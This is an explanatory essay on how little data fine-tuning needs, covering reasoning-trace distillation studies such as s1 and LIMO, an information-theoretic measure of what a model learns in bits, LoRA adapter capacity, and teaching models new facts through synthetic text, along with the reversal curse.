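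In follow-up tests on a 7-billion-parameter version, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of examples up to 16-fold without improving the answers, as rated by another model. Filtering the examples for quality raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 multi-turn dialogues to the original 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%. They concluded that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning on conversations mainly teaches it which style to answer in.

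That conclusion depends on the measure used. People prefer well-formatted answers, but good formatting may not raise scores on a test with right and wrong answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task-specific examples worked far better on school mathematics and on questions that take several steps to answer. LIMA's result therefore does not show that any 1,000 good examples are enough.

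### From 1,000 reasoning traces to 29

In 2025 several groups tried the same thing with reasoning. They fine-tuned an ordinary model to reproduce reasoning traces, the long working that a reasoning model writes out before its answer. Most used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The exam has 30 problems, so each is worth about 3.3 percentage points. The strongest models now solve nearly all such problems, so the scores are useful here only for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.

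*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 questions with traces written by Google's Gemini. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the word "Wait" was added whenever it was about to stop, which made it keep working. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 problems and reported a rise from 16.5% to 57.1%. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) used 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released that January by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reported a rise from 23.3% to 60.0%.

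The table also includes MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems. All rows start from the same model.

| Study | Training examples | AIME 2024, before and after (%) | MATH500, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 selected | 26.7 to 50.0 | 84.0 to 93.0 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 at random | 26.7 to 36.7 | 84.0 to 90.6 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | all 59,000 | 26.7 to 53.3 | 84.0 to 92.8 |
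| Ye and colleagues | 817 selected | 16.5 to 57.1 | 79.4 to 94.8 |
| Ye and colleagues | 114,000 from OpenThoughts | 16.5 to 50.2 | 79.4 to 80.6 |
| Ye and colleagues | 100,000 from NuminaMath | 16.5 to 6.5 | 79.4 to 59.2 |
| Ward and colleagues | 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces | 23.3 to 60.0 | 83.4 to 92.2 |

The same model's starting scores on AIME differ by ten points between studies. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 randomised attempts at each problem, Muennighoff and colleagues took the model's single most probable answer, and Ward and colleagues left out problems with figures. Differences of a few points between studies therefore mean very little.

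The smallest number comes from *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, also from 2025, in which 29 DeepSeek-R1 traces were enough for a substantial gain in the same 32-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion and 1.5-billion versions gained little or got worse. Their loss on held-out traces had improved all the same, so the small models had become better at predicting the text of a solution without becoming better at finding one. (Reinforcement learning has gone as low as a single example, at a much higher cost in computation.)

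The 29 traces are fewer than the 50 to 5,000 examples in Je and Raffel's tests, but each trace is very long. Ward and colleagues' 1,000 traces totaled roughly 10 million tokens, or about 10,000 each. If the 29 traces were about as long, they totaled some 290,000 tokens, nearly 40% of the text in LIMA's 1,000 examples.

### How much the selection of examples matters

The reasoning studies used so few examples partly because they selected them carefully from large collections, whereas Je and Raffel drew theirs at random.

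Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions. They removed badly formatted ones, then any that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring questions with long traces. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 questions selected this way gave a score of 50.0% on AIME, compared with 36.7% for a random 1,000 from the collection. Choosing 1,000 for variety alone left the score at 26.7%, the same as before fine-tuning. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between the selected and random sets is four problems. On MATH500, a much larger test, the random 1,000 achieved almost three quarters of the selected set's gain.

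Ye and colleagues selected far more aggressively. They began with tens of millions of problems, discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and then kept only problems that DeepSeek-R1 and other strong models often got wrong. In a separate test, fine-tuning on 500 past AIME problems gave a score 16 points higher than fine-tuning on 500 easy ones. The test exam was also an AIME, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with its style, though the same model also did best on MATH500.

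The figure of 817 examples doesn't include the computation used for this filtering. Suppose the first filter covered 10 million problems, with two attempts of 500 tokens at each. The model would have written 10 billion tokens, over 700 times the maximum size of the finished training set at its limit of 16,384 tokens per example.

Later papers disagree about how to select examples. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that variety in the types of reasoning steps matters more than variety in topics. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) reports strong results in mathematics and coding from about 800 examples, chosen by criteria beyond difficulty and length. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) is the best evidence that selection is not the whole explanation. Training on a random 1,000 of 10,000 worked solutions, instead of all of them, lowered the final score by only 1.2 points. However, the model was also trained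 with reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, which may have made up for some of the missing examples.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), the newest survey of the subject, concludes that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough and that adding more can hurt. I think this overstates the evidence, at least for large models, so the bigger datasets are worth a closer look.

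Larger datasets helped in several comparisons. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists an AIME score of 68.0% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on OpenThoughts data, against 57.1% for LIMO. Ye and colleagues' run on 114,000 OpenThoughts examples had scored 50.2%, so their comparison probably understates what the larger set can do. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model of the same size on 800,000 examples and reached 72.6%. Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% before fine-tuning, and their 1,000 examples produced about half of the gain from that score to DeepSeek's, with 1/800 of the data.

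*OpenThoughts* (2025) reports a similar result. A model trained on 894,000 examples averaged 42.6% across the paper's tests, clearly higher than models trained on random samples of 31,600 questions from various collections. The source of the questions also varied and made a large difference. Diminishing returns of this kind would explain why Ai2 used 2.25 million examples for Olmo 3 Think.

### Traces from stronger models

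The NuminaMath row in the table shows how much the training solutions matter. Those 100,000 examples had shorter worked solutions, and training on them lowered the model's AIME score from 16.5% to 6.5%. When Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels of quality, training on the best level gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst.

The solutions that work well come mostly from reasoning models, which needed far more training than the model that learns from them. According to *Learning to Reason* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 could write its traces only after training that combined human-annotated data, reinforcement learning and specialised techniques. The fine-tuned model then comes close to its teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues' model scored 56.7% on AIME, compared with 60.0% for Gemini, which wrote the traces it was trained on.

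Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or 7 GPU-hours. At the rate used for Olmo, that is about 8 kilowatt-hours. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours, or about 470 kilowatt-hours. Neither figure includes the electricity Google used to train Gemini or to generate the 59,000 traces with it. Generating the traces took the same amount of electricity whether 1,000 or all of them were used for training.

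The traces do not have to be right. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the answers correct in Muennighoff and colleagues' 1,000 examples. If training on wrong solutions works almost as well as training on right ones, the model must be learning how to work through a problem, including checking its work and changing approach, more than particular mathematics.

### What the base model had already met

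Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in its trillions of pretraining tokens and that fine-tuning only activates the ability, so a few examples suffice because they need to supply little information. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the same argument from the same result.

Ye and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining data by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on their 817 problems. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5, but was pretrained on less mathematics and code, of lower quality. After fine-tuning, Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for Qwen2.5. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) varied the pretraining data directly and found that a model pretrained with reasoning data gained the most from heavy fine-tuning.

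Ward and colleagues trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter with about 0.03% as many parameters as the model, and it achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three tests. The adapter still had about 10 million parameters, roughly one for every token in the training data, so it was large enough to learn a good deal from that data. Its small size relative to the model therefore doesn't rule out a new ability. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had also been through Alibaba's post-training before any of these studies began, and we can't tell from them what it learned there and what it learned in pretraining.

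Small models can also learn to reason from traces, but they need many more of them. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), models with 3 and 7 billion parameters did well after fine-tuning on larger curated collections. A 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) scored 28.1% with 10,000 traces and 35.1% with 50,000, and it was still improving at the end. Those 50,000 traces are about 1,700 times the 29 that were enough for a substantial gain at 32 billion parameters. Training took 8.8 GPU-hours, slightly more than Muennighoff and colleagues needed for a model twenty times the size.

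## Fine-tuning measured in bits

The number of examples alone does not explain why a large model learned to reason from a few dozen traces while a small one needed tens of thousands. The large model may already have been able to reason and needed only a cue, while the small one had to learn the skill. Donoway and colleagues call it elicitation when fine-tuning brings out an ability the base model already has, and teaching when it adds one the model lacked. Testing a model before fine-tuning cannot always separate the two, because a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score. Donoway and colleagues therefore measure how many bits of useful information a model takes from its training data.

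### Alice sends Bob the labels

Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have an identical one. Bob has the base model, every detail of her training procedure and the inputs of her training examples, but not the correct answers, or labels. Alice could send him the trained parameters, which would take 128 billion bits for a model with 8 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers. Sending the labels and letting Bob repeat the training would take far fewer bits.

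Alice sends the labels one at a time. Before each one, both copies of the model assign a probability to every possible label. Alice uses these probabilities to encode the true label by arithmetic coding, and Bob uses them to decode it. Both then train on that example in the same way, so their copies stay identical and usually predict the next label a little better. The length of Alice's message is the sum of the model's losses, each measured just before the model trains on that example.

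Part of the bill has nothing to do with learning. Even the finished model is unsure about some labels, and Alice would have to pay for that uncertainty if she had used the finished model from the start. Subtracting this cost leaves the excess description length (EDL):

EDL = (l_1 + l_2 + ... + l_n) − n × L_test

Here l_i is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

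Suppose a model is fine-tuned to sort customers' emails into eight folders, using six labelled emails. It gives the right folder a probability of 1/8 for the first email, 1/4 for the next two and 1/2 for the last three. The labels therefore take 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10 bits to encode. Without a model, they would take 3 bits each, or 18 in total. After training, the model's loss on new emails averages half a bit, so six labels would take 3 bits. The excess description length (EDL) is 10 − 3 = 7 bits.

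Alice sends only the labels, because Bob already has the emails. Further passes over the same six emails add no bits, since Bob has the labels by then, but they can raise the EDL by lowering the final test loss. Both terms of the EDL can be computed from ordinary records. The sum is the area under the loss curve for the first pass, and the second term comes from the loss on any held-out test set. An older measure, surplus description length, instead subtracts the lowest loss that any setting of the parameters could reach, which nobody knows for a language model. The EDL of a single run depends on which examples Alice drew and in what order, so Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting its variance.

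### Random labels

Now suppose someone labels 1,000 emails "urgent" or "not urgent" by tossing a coin. Earlier labels don't help predict later ones, so Alice needs one bit to send each label, or 1,000 bits in total. With enough passes, the model can memorise every label, but it still can't predict the label of a new email better than chance. The second term is therefore also 1,000 bits, and the EDL is zero. Donoway and colleagues report that the EDL fell to nearly zero when they randomly shuffled a dataset's labels.

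Whether the EDL is zero depends on when training stops. A model that has memorised random labels tends to be confident about new emails and wrong about half of them. If its test loss rises to 1.5 bits per email, the EDL is 1,000 − 1,500 = −500 bits. A clearly negative EDL is therefore a sign of overfitting.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead subtract the finished model's loss on the training labels themselves, and call the result the regret. In the coin-toss case, the regret is 1,000 − 0 = 1,000 bits, because it includes everything the model memorised, while EDL counts only what helps with new examples. The paper proves that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least the number of bits needed to describe the trained parameters. Across networks trained on two standard sets of small images, regret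 had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes an exchange rate, the number of bits that carry over to a new question for each bit that fine-tuning removes from the code length of the training examples. The same units apply to in-context learning, where examples in the prompt act as a temporary, low-rank change to the weights that the model recomputes for each question.

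### What one example can settle

Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?" to explain how fine-tuning on very little data can have a large effect. A model could reasonably answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One worked example shows which kind of answer the user wants, and the model can apply that to every later question.

In the formal version, the learner considers m equally likely rules. If only one rule fits the first example, the learner's uncertainty falls from log2(m) bits to zero. With 1,024 rules, that example removes 10 bits.

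When the rules are equally likely and each gives a definite answer, the number of bits needed to send a label always equals the bits of uncertainty it removes. If just one of the 1,024 rules predicts "yes", the learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, and Alice needs 10 bits to send it. If half the rules predict "yes", Alice needs one bit, and the label eliminates only half of them. The arithmetic therefore does not support Donoway and colleagues' claim that a yes-or-no label, which carries at most one bit on average, can remove all 10 bits while adding only one bit to the EDL. Their proposition assumes both that a single rule fits the example and that the rules are evenly divided among the possible labels. Both can be true only if there are as many labels as rules, and then the label adds as many bits to the EDL as it removes in uncertainty.

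The practical point still holds, but for different reasons. In language tasks the label is usually text, and a 10,000-token reasoning trace can contain many bits. Pretraining has also shortened the list of likely rules. Ten bits can select one of 1,024 ways of responding that a base model already has, whereas a network with random weights has no such list. The model also needs to learn those 10 bits only once to use them on every later question.

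### How elicitation and teaching differ

If fine-tuning only has to select a rule, and selecting it takes 10 bits, further examples add nothing to that total. The average EDL therefore falls immediately, from 10 bits per example after one example to 1 bit after ten and 0.1 bits after a hundred.

The curve is different when fine-tuning teaches the model something new. Suppose a task consists of 100 separate concepts, and each example is about one of them, chosen at random. Encoding a label takes 10 bits if the concept is new to the model and none if it has come up before. The first ten labels take about 96 bits in total. But roughly nine in ten new examples would still be about an unknown concept, so the second term is about 90 bits and the EDL is only about 5 bits.

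| Training examples | Elicitation, EDL per example | Teaching, EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 100 | 0.1 bits | 2.7 bits |
| 180 | 0.06 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.01 bits | 1.0 bits |

When fine-tuning teaches a model new concepts, the average rises until the model has seen about 1.8 examples per concept, then falls as new examples repeat known concepts. Donoway and colleagues look for this early rise, but learning the layout of an answer, such as "The answer is X", can obscure it. A model learns the layout quickly, which adds bits early on. They therefore advise counting only the tokens of the answer itself.

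*Bits That Count* (2026) tested these predictions in companion experiments on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Both patterns appeared in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. When a model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example could often unlock a large share of its best performance. When the model lacked the ability, teaching it to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

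The best evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference is an experiment in which Donoway and colleagues first taught models a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured how much information they needed for the target task. That amount fell by a factor of 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation.

An earlier study by Donoway's group, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), limited the number of trained parameters instead of the amount of data. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the base model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The relationship followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve across tasks, model sizes and model families. At 16 bits per parameter, 100 parameters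 hold at most 1,600 bits and 10,000 hold at most 160,000.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an even smaller update, with 13 parameters (26 bytes), on top of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model then correctly answered 91% of the problems in a standard school mathematics test. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. The 26 bytes are only the size of the finished update. Finding it took a large amount of computation, and the model generated far more than 26 bytes of text during training.

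### How many bits an adapter can hold

An update's size in 16-bit numbers is only an upper limit on the information it contains. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measures how much LoRA adapters store by training them to memorise random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to encode, so a sequence takes 704, and knowledge of language cannot reduce that. If the adapted model can encode a sequence in 100 bits, the adapter must be storing the other 604. Tan and colleagues added sequences until the total stored stopped rising, then divided that total by the number of trained parameters.

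Full fine-tuning of a base model with 2.2 million parameters stored 3.95 bits per parameter. LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4, depending on their rank and which layers they modified. Adapters of about 37,000 parameters stored 50% more on the feed-forward layers than on the attention layers. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. These are lower bounds, since the totals were still rising slowly when training ended. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

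An ordinary task uses very little of this. Tan and colleagues trained a 2.2-million-parameter adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, raising accuracy from the base model's 77% to about 95%. After adjusting for differences in difficulty, the adapter compressed its training answers by only 193 bits more than similar answers it had not seen. Those bits are what it memorised about particular sums, so they are not part of the EDL. An adapter trained by reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy with 57 bits of memorisation.

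Arbitrary information is much more expensive. When Tan and colleagues planted made-up eight-digit identifiers in the training data, worth 26.4 bits each, supervised fine-tuning stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. (The adapter went through the data three times, so it saw each identifier three times as often.)

Donoway and colleagues divided the EDL by the number of trainable parameters and looked for the point beyond which adapters fall behind full fine-tuning. For teaching, that point was above 1 bit per parameter, close to the storage that Tan and colleagues measured. For elicitation, it was between 0.01 and 0.1 bits per parameter. At least 95% of the adapter's storage is unused at that point, so lack of space cannot explain the limit, and they do not identify the cause. The figures still give a rough way to choose an adapter's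 size. Eliciting an ability that takes 1,000 bits would need 10,000 to 100,000 parameters, while teaching one that takes a million bits would need up to about a million.

### Pretraining in the same unit

A network that starts from random weights has everything to learn, so the same subtraction can be applied to pretraining, at least as a rough estimate. The scaling law gives the loss after t tokens as E + A/N^a + B/t^b. If we read it as a learning curve, this is the loss on the next token just before the model trains on it. The final test loss is the same expression with t = D, the total number of tokens. Subtracting one from the other cancels E and the term for model size, which leaves an excess of B/t^b − B/D^b at each token. Adding this up over all D tokens gives

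EDL = B × D^(1−b)/(1−b) − B × D^(1−b) = B × D^(1−b) × b/(1−b)

in nats. For 15 trillion tokens and the constants published in 2022, D^0.72 is 3.07 × 10^9. Multiplying by 410.7 and by 0.28/0.72 gives 4.9 × 10^11 nats, or 7 × 10^11 bits. Since those constants have been superseded, the table repeats the calculation with the later fits.

| Constants | Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | Bits per token |
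|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 7.1 × 10^11 bits | 0.047 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 3.9 × 10^11 bits | 0.026 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 5.7 × 10^11 bits | 0.038 |

With the corrected Chinchilla constants, then, a model absorbs about one bit for every 38 tokens it reads.

The estimate assumes that the scaling law describes the loss in the middle of a run, but researchers fitted it to the final losses of complete runs. Developers reduce the learning rate towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss, so the losses logged during a real run would probably add up to a larger total. The formula better fits Yang and colleagues' version of the code, in which Alice and Bob train a new model on everything sent so far before each new block of data.

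The runs behind the 2022 constants used 5 to 500 billion tokens. Below that range the formula overstates the loss, giving an infinite value at zero tokens, but the first 5 billion tokens contribute less than 2% of the total. Any error above the range matters more, because about three quarters of the total comes from tokens beyond the first 500 billion. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that the form of the law and its constants can change with a model's architecture and size.

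A more serious problem is that the formula ignores model size. By this formula, a model with 1 billion parameters would also absorb 3.9 × 10^11 bits from 15 trillion tokens, or 390 bits per parameter, far more than a 16-bit number can hold. The problem also affects real models. For Olmo 3 32B and its 5.5 trillion tokens, the corrected constants give 2.1 × 10^11 bits, or 6.5 per parameter, compared with the 3.95 that Tan and colleagues measured for full fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, put the limit for factual knowledge at 2 bits per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B would stay below both figures, with between 1 and 1.75 bits per parameter from pretraining on 15 trillion tokens.

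The excess arises because EDL adds up the extra bits needed to encode examples while the model is still learning, so the same pattern is counted many times if the model learns slowly. A rule that saves one bit per example but takes 1,000 examples to learn can add hundreds of bits to EDL, even if a single bit would describe it. Donoway and colleagues accept that EDL depends on the training procedure, and show that lowering the learning rate alone can raise it. This fits Liu and Gore's suggestion that gradient steps work slowly. The figure of 4 to 7 × 10^11 bits is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the information pretraining leaves in the parameters.

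Zhou and colleagues used 750,000 tokens to turn a base model into a general assistant. If we assume that each token took 0.2 more bits to encode on the first pass than after training, the EDL would be 150,000 bits. Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens is 20 million times as large as that fine-tuning run when measured in tokens, but about 3 million times as large when measured in bits.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
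| 13 parameters trained by reinforcement learning | 208 |
| 100 random parameters, up to half of the performance gap | at most 1,600 |
| Fine-tuning on 750,000 tokens, at 0.2 bits each | 150,000 |
| 10,000 random parameters, about 95% of the gap | at most 160,000 |
| Rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model, filled | about 80 million |
| Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | 390 to 710 billion |

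The rows do not all measure the same thing. The trained-parameter rows give the size of the finished update, the adapter row gives its storage size, and the other two give the number of bits used in learning. Twofold or threefold differences between rows are therefore not meaningful, but the pretraining and fine-tuning rows differ by a factor of millions.

Olmo's pretraining used about 1,172 megawatt-hours, or 4.2 × 10^12 joules, which by this estimate is about 20 joules per bit absorbed. If the parameters hold no more than 3.95 bits each, the figure is over 30 joules. Fine-tuning uses the same energy per token, about 0.8 joules for a model of that size, so at 0.2 bits per token it uses about 4 joules per bit. Fine-tuning therefore uses only several times less energy per bit than pretraining, and most of its energy saving comes from needing far fewer bits.

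### Why a few bits are enough after pretraining

Tan and colleagues found that pretraining does not increase how much new information an adapter can store. An adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored slightly more than the same adapter on a pretrained network, once they let it adjust the scale of the network's output. Pretraining must therefore help by reducing how much new information the model needs to store to learn a task.

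Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta measured that need in 2020, in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They froze a pretrained model's parameters and trained only a short list of d numbers. A fixed random map turned each change in those numbers into a change in all the model's parameters:

new parameters = pretrained parameters + P × (d trained numbers)

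P is random and never changes, so fine-tuning can move the model only within a random d-dimensional slice of parameter space. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that achieves 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, a 2019 language model whose larger version has about 355 million parameters, adjusting 200 numbers was enough to reach that threshold on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. If a random slice that small contains a good solution, good solutions must be very common near the pretrained parameters. The intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining went on, and larger models tended to have lower ones.

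Without pretraining, a network needs many more trained numbers relative to its size. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network of 6,634 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. Training 1,912 numbers, randomly mapped to the full set of parameters, gave about 90% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for training all the parameters. Those 1,912 numbers equal more than a quarter of the network's parameter count, whereas RoBERTa needed fewer than one trained number per million parameters. The task and the size of the network also differ, so pretraining accounts for only part of the difference.

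Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin gave a theoretical account the same year, in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*. They write each task as a function f(h(x)), where h is a representation that all the tasks share and f is a small "head" for the task at hand. Let C(H) be the complexity of the set of possible representations and C(F) that of the possible heads. Learning from t tasks then takes a number of examples that grows as

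C(H) + t × C(F)

while a new task, once h is known, needs a number that grows only as C(F). The learner pays for the representation once.

Suppose each input has 1,000 numbers, the representation h combines them into 10 features, and each task's head weighs those 10 features. Then h has 10,000 weights and each head has 10. Learning 500 tasks together takes on the order of 10,000 + 500 × 10 = 15,000 examples, or 30 per task. The next task takes about 10 examples. A learner without h would need about 1,000, because it would have to fit a weight for each of the 1,000 numbers.

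The result holds only if the earlier tasks are diverse enough. If none of them depends on a feature that the new task needs, h may omit that feature, and a small head cannot recover it. This is consistent with the poor results that Ye and colleagues got from the older Qwen model, which had less mathematics in its pretraining data. It also suggests that facts absent from pretraining will take a lot of data to add. The theory fits language models only loosely, because pretraining is not divided into labelled tasks and fine-tuning usually changes the representation as well as the head.

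### What a count of bits leaves out

EDL measures how much a model's predictions improve, whatever the reason. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model can gain bits by exploiting a statistical regularity as easily as by understanding the task. The small models in *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* learned to predict solutions but not to find them. They could have had an EDL well above zero, which would not have shown whether they could do mathematics.

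Measuring in bits also weights each improvement by how often it applies. Learning a rule that saves 10 bits on one question in a thousand lowers the average test loss by only 0.01 bits, even if that question matters most, such as one about a dangerous combination of drugs. A change in tone that saves 0.1 bits on every answer lowers the loss ten times as much.

Fine-tuning can unlock a valuable ability with only a few bits of information, because the model already learned the ability in pretraining. Donoway and colleagues conclude that if a base model has a dangerous ability that it doesn't show, someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out. Teaching a model an ability it lacks takes far more information.

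## Teaching a pretrained model new facts

A few examples can bring out an ability that a base model already has, but not a fact that was missing from its training data. To teach a model facts from sources such as a company's internal files or an obscure book, developers usually continue pretraining on the documents. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier projects that adapted models to medicine, law or code this way using 15 to 620 billion tokens, and reports trying it with 1.3 million.

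### 265 articles and 4,609 questions

Yang and colleagues used 265 articles and short books, from science fiction to journalism, averaging about 5,000 tokens each. The texts came from QuALITY, a reading test with 10 to 20 multiple-choice questions on each text. They added the title and author to every question so that it made sense on its own, then tested models on all 4,609 questions without showing them the texts. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. Llama 3 8B, the base model they planned to train, scored 39.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time, scored 51.3%, and 86.1% when it could read the article.

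Continuing Llama's pretraining on the articles themselves lowered its score. Yang and colleagues then had a model rephrase every article many times, in easier and harder language, until they had 38 million tokens. Training on these paraphrases raised the score, but each further batch added less.

In EntiGraph, the method that worked better, a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) first lists the people, places and ideas in an article. It then rereads the article with two or three items from the list and writes about how they are related in the text. A list of 50 items contains 1,225 pairs, so the method can produce a lot of text without repeating itself. EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for every token in the articles.

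Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on two passes through the synthetic text. About a tenth of the training batches contained ordinary pretraining text instead, to keep the model from forgetting earlier knowledge. The score rose to 56.2%. In runs on smaller portions of the synthetic text, each doubling of the amount of text added about the same number of points.

| Model | Text in the prompt | Accuracy |
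|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on 455 million synthetic tokens | none | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | retrieved passages | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on 455 million synthetic tokens | retrieved passages | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | none | 51.3% |
| GPT-4 | whole article | 86.1% |

"Retrieved passages" means that a search program found the passages most relevant to each question and put them in the prompt.

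If we assume that Llama answered at random whenever it had not learned the answer, it had learned the answers to 19% of the questions before this training and 42% afterwards. The training used 910 million tokens of text about a collection of only 1.3 million tokens.

Training on questions and answers was quicker. Yang and colleagues had a model turn the articles into question-and-answer pairs, and training on 28 million tokens of these gave a score similar to EntiGraph's. But generating the pairs cost more than $5,000, because the model had to process long articles to produce short questions. This kind of training also prepares a model for only one kind of task.

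### Facts stored under the wrong cue

Experiments with invented people suggest why the plain articles taught so little. In 2023 Allen-Zhu and Li generated six-sentence biographies of 100,000 people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. They pretrained small models on the biographies alone, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

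The models could recite the biographies almost perfectly, yet they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. More repetition and larger models did not help. A model with 682 million parameters trained for 1,350 passes over the biographies still failed with every fine-tuning setting Allen-Zhu and Li tried.

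Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order. New wording alone raised it to 41%, and shuffling the same six sentences five ways raised it to 70%.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each attribute from a model's internal state at different points in a biography. In a model trained on single biographies, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time, close to chance, until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to everything that came before it, including the birthday and university, so a question that gives only the person's name does not supply the needed cue. In the model trained on five varied biographies, the classifier could read all six attributes almost immediately after the name.

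Two changes to pretraining also helped. Mixing the questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, gave 86.6% accuracy on questions about the other half, even when each person had only one biography. Varying the biographies of only some people also raised accuracy for the others. The web has many accounts of famous people, so a model pretrained on it should store facts about obscure people better than Allen-Zhu and Li's first models did. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same biographies, also treats varied wording as what separates knowledge from memorisation.

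### Learning "A is B" without "B is A"

Varied wording does not help a model recall a fact in reverse if every version gives the fact in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all with the name first. Given the description, the largest model never produced the right name, and it gave that name no higher a probability than a random one. When trained on facts with the description first, the model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time, but it could describe a person from the name only 0.1% of the time. Training on 40,000 statements instead of 3,000 made no difference.

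The failure follows from next-token prediction, because training on the Barrington sentence teaches the model to predict the film from the name but not the name from the film.

Berglund and colleagues found signs of the same problem in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. They treat this as tentative evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained.

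Newer models still have this problem. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model released in 2025, on similar facts. Most facts appeared in both directions in the training data, but the model scored close to 0% in reverse on those that appeared in only one.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then preceded each sentence with a copy that had some words hidden, so that the model had to predict those words from the rest. Accuracy on the reversed celebrity facts rose to 45.0%, but fell back to 0% when they hid only words other than the ones a reversed question asks for. The model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse were about as far apart as those of unrelated facts, which suggests that it had stored them separately. They did not test any model larger than 4 billion parameters.

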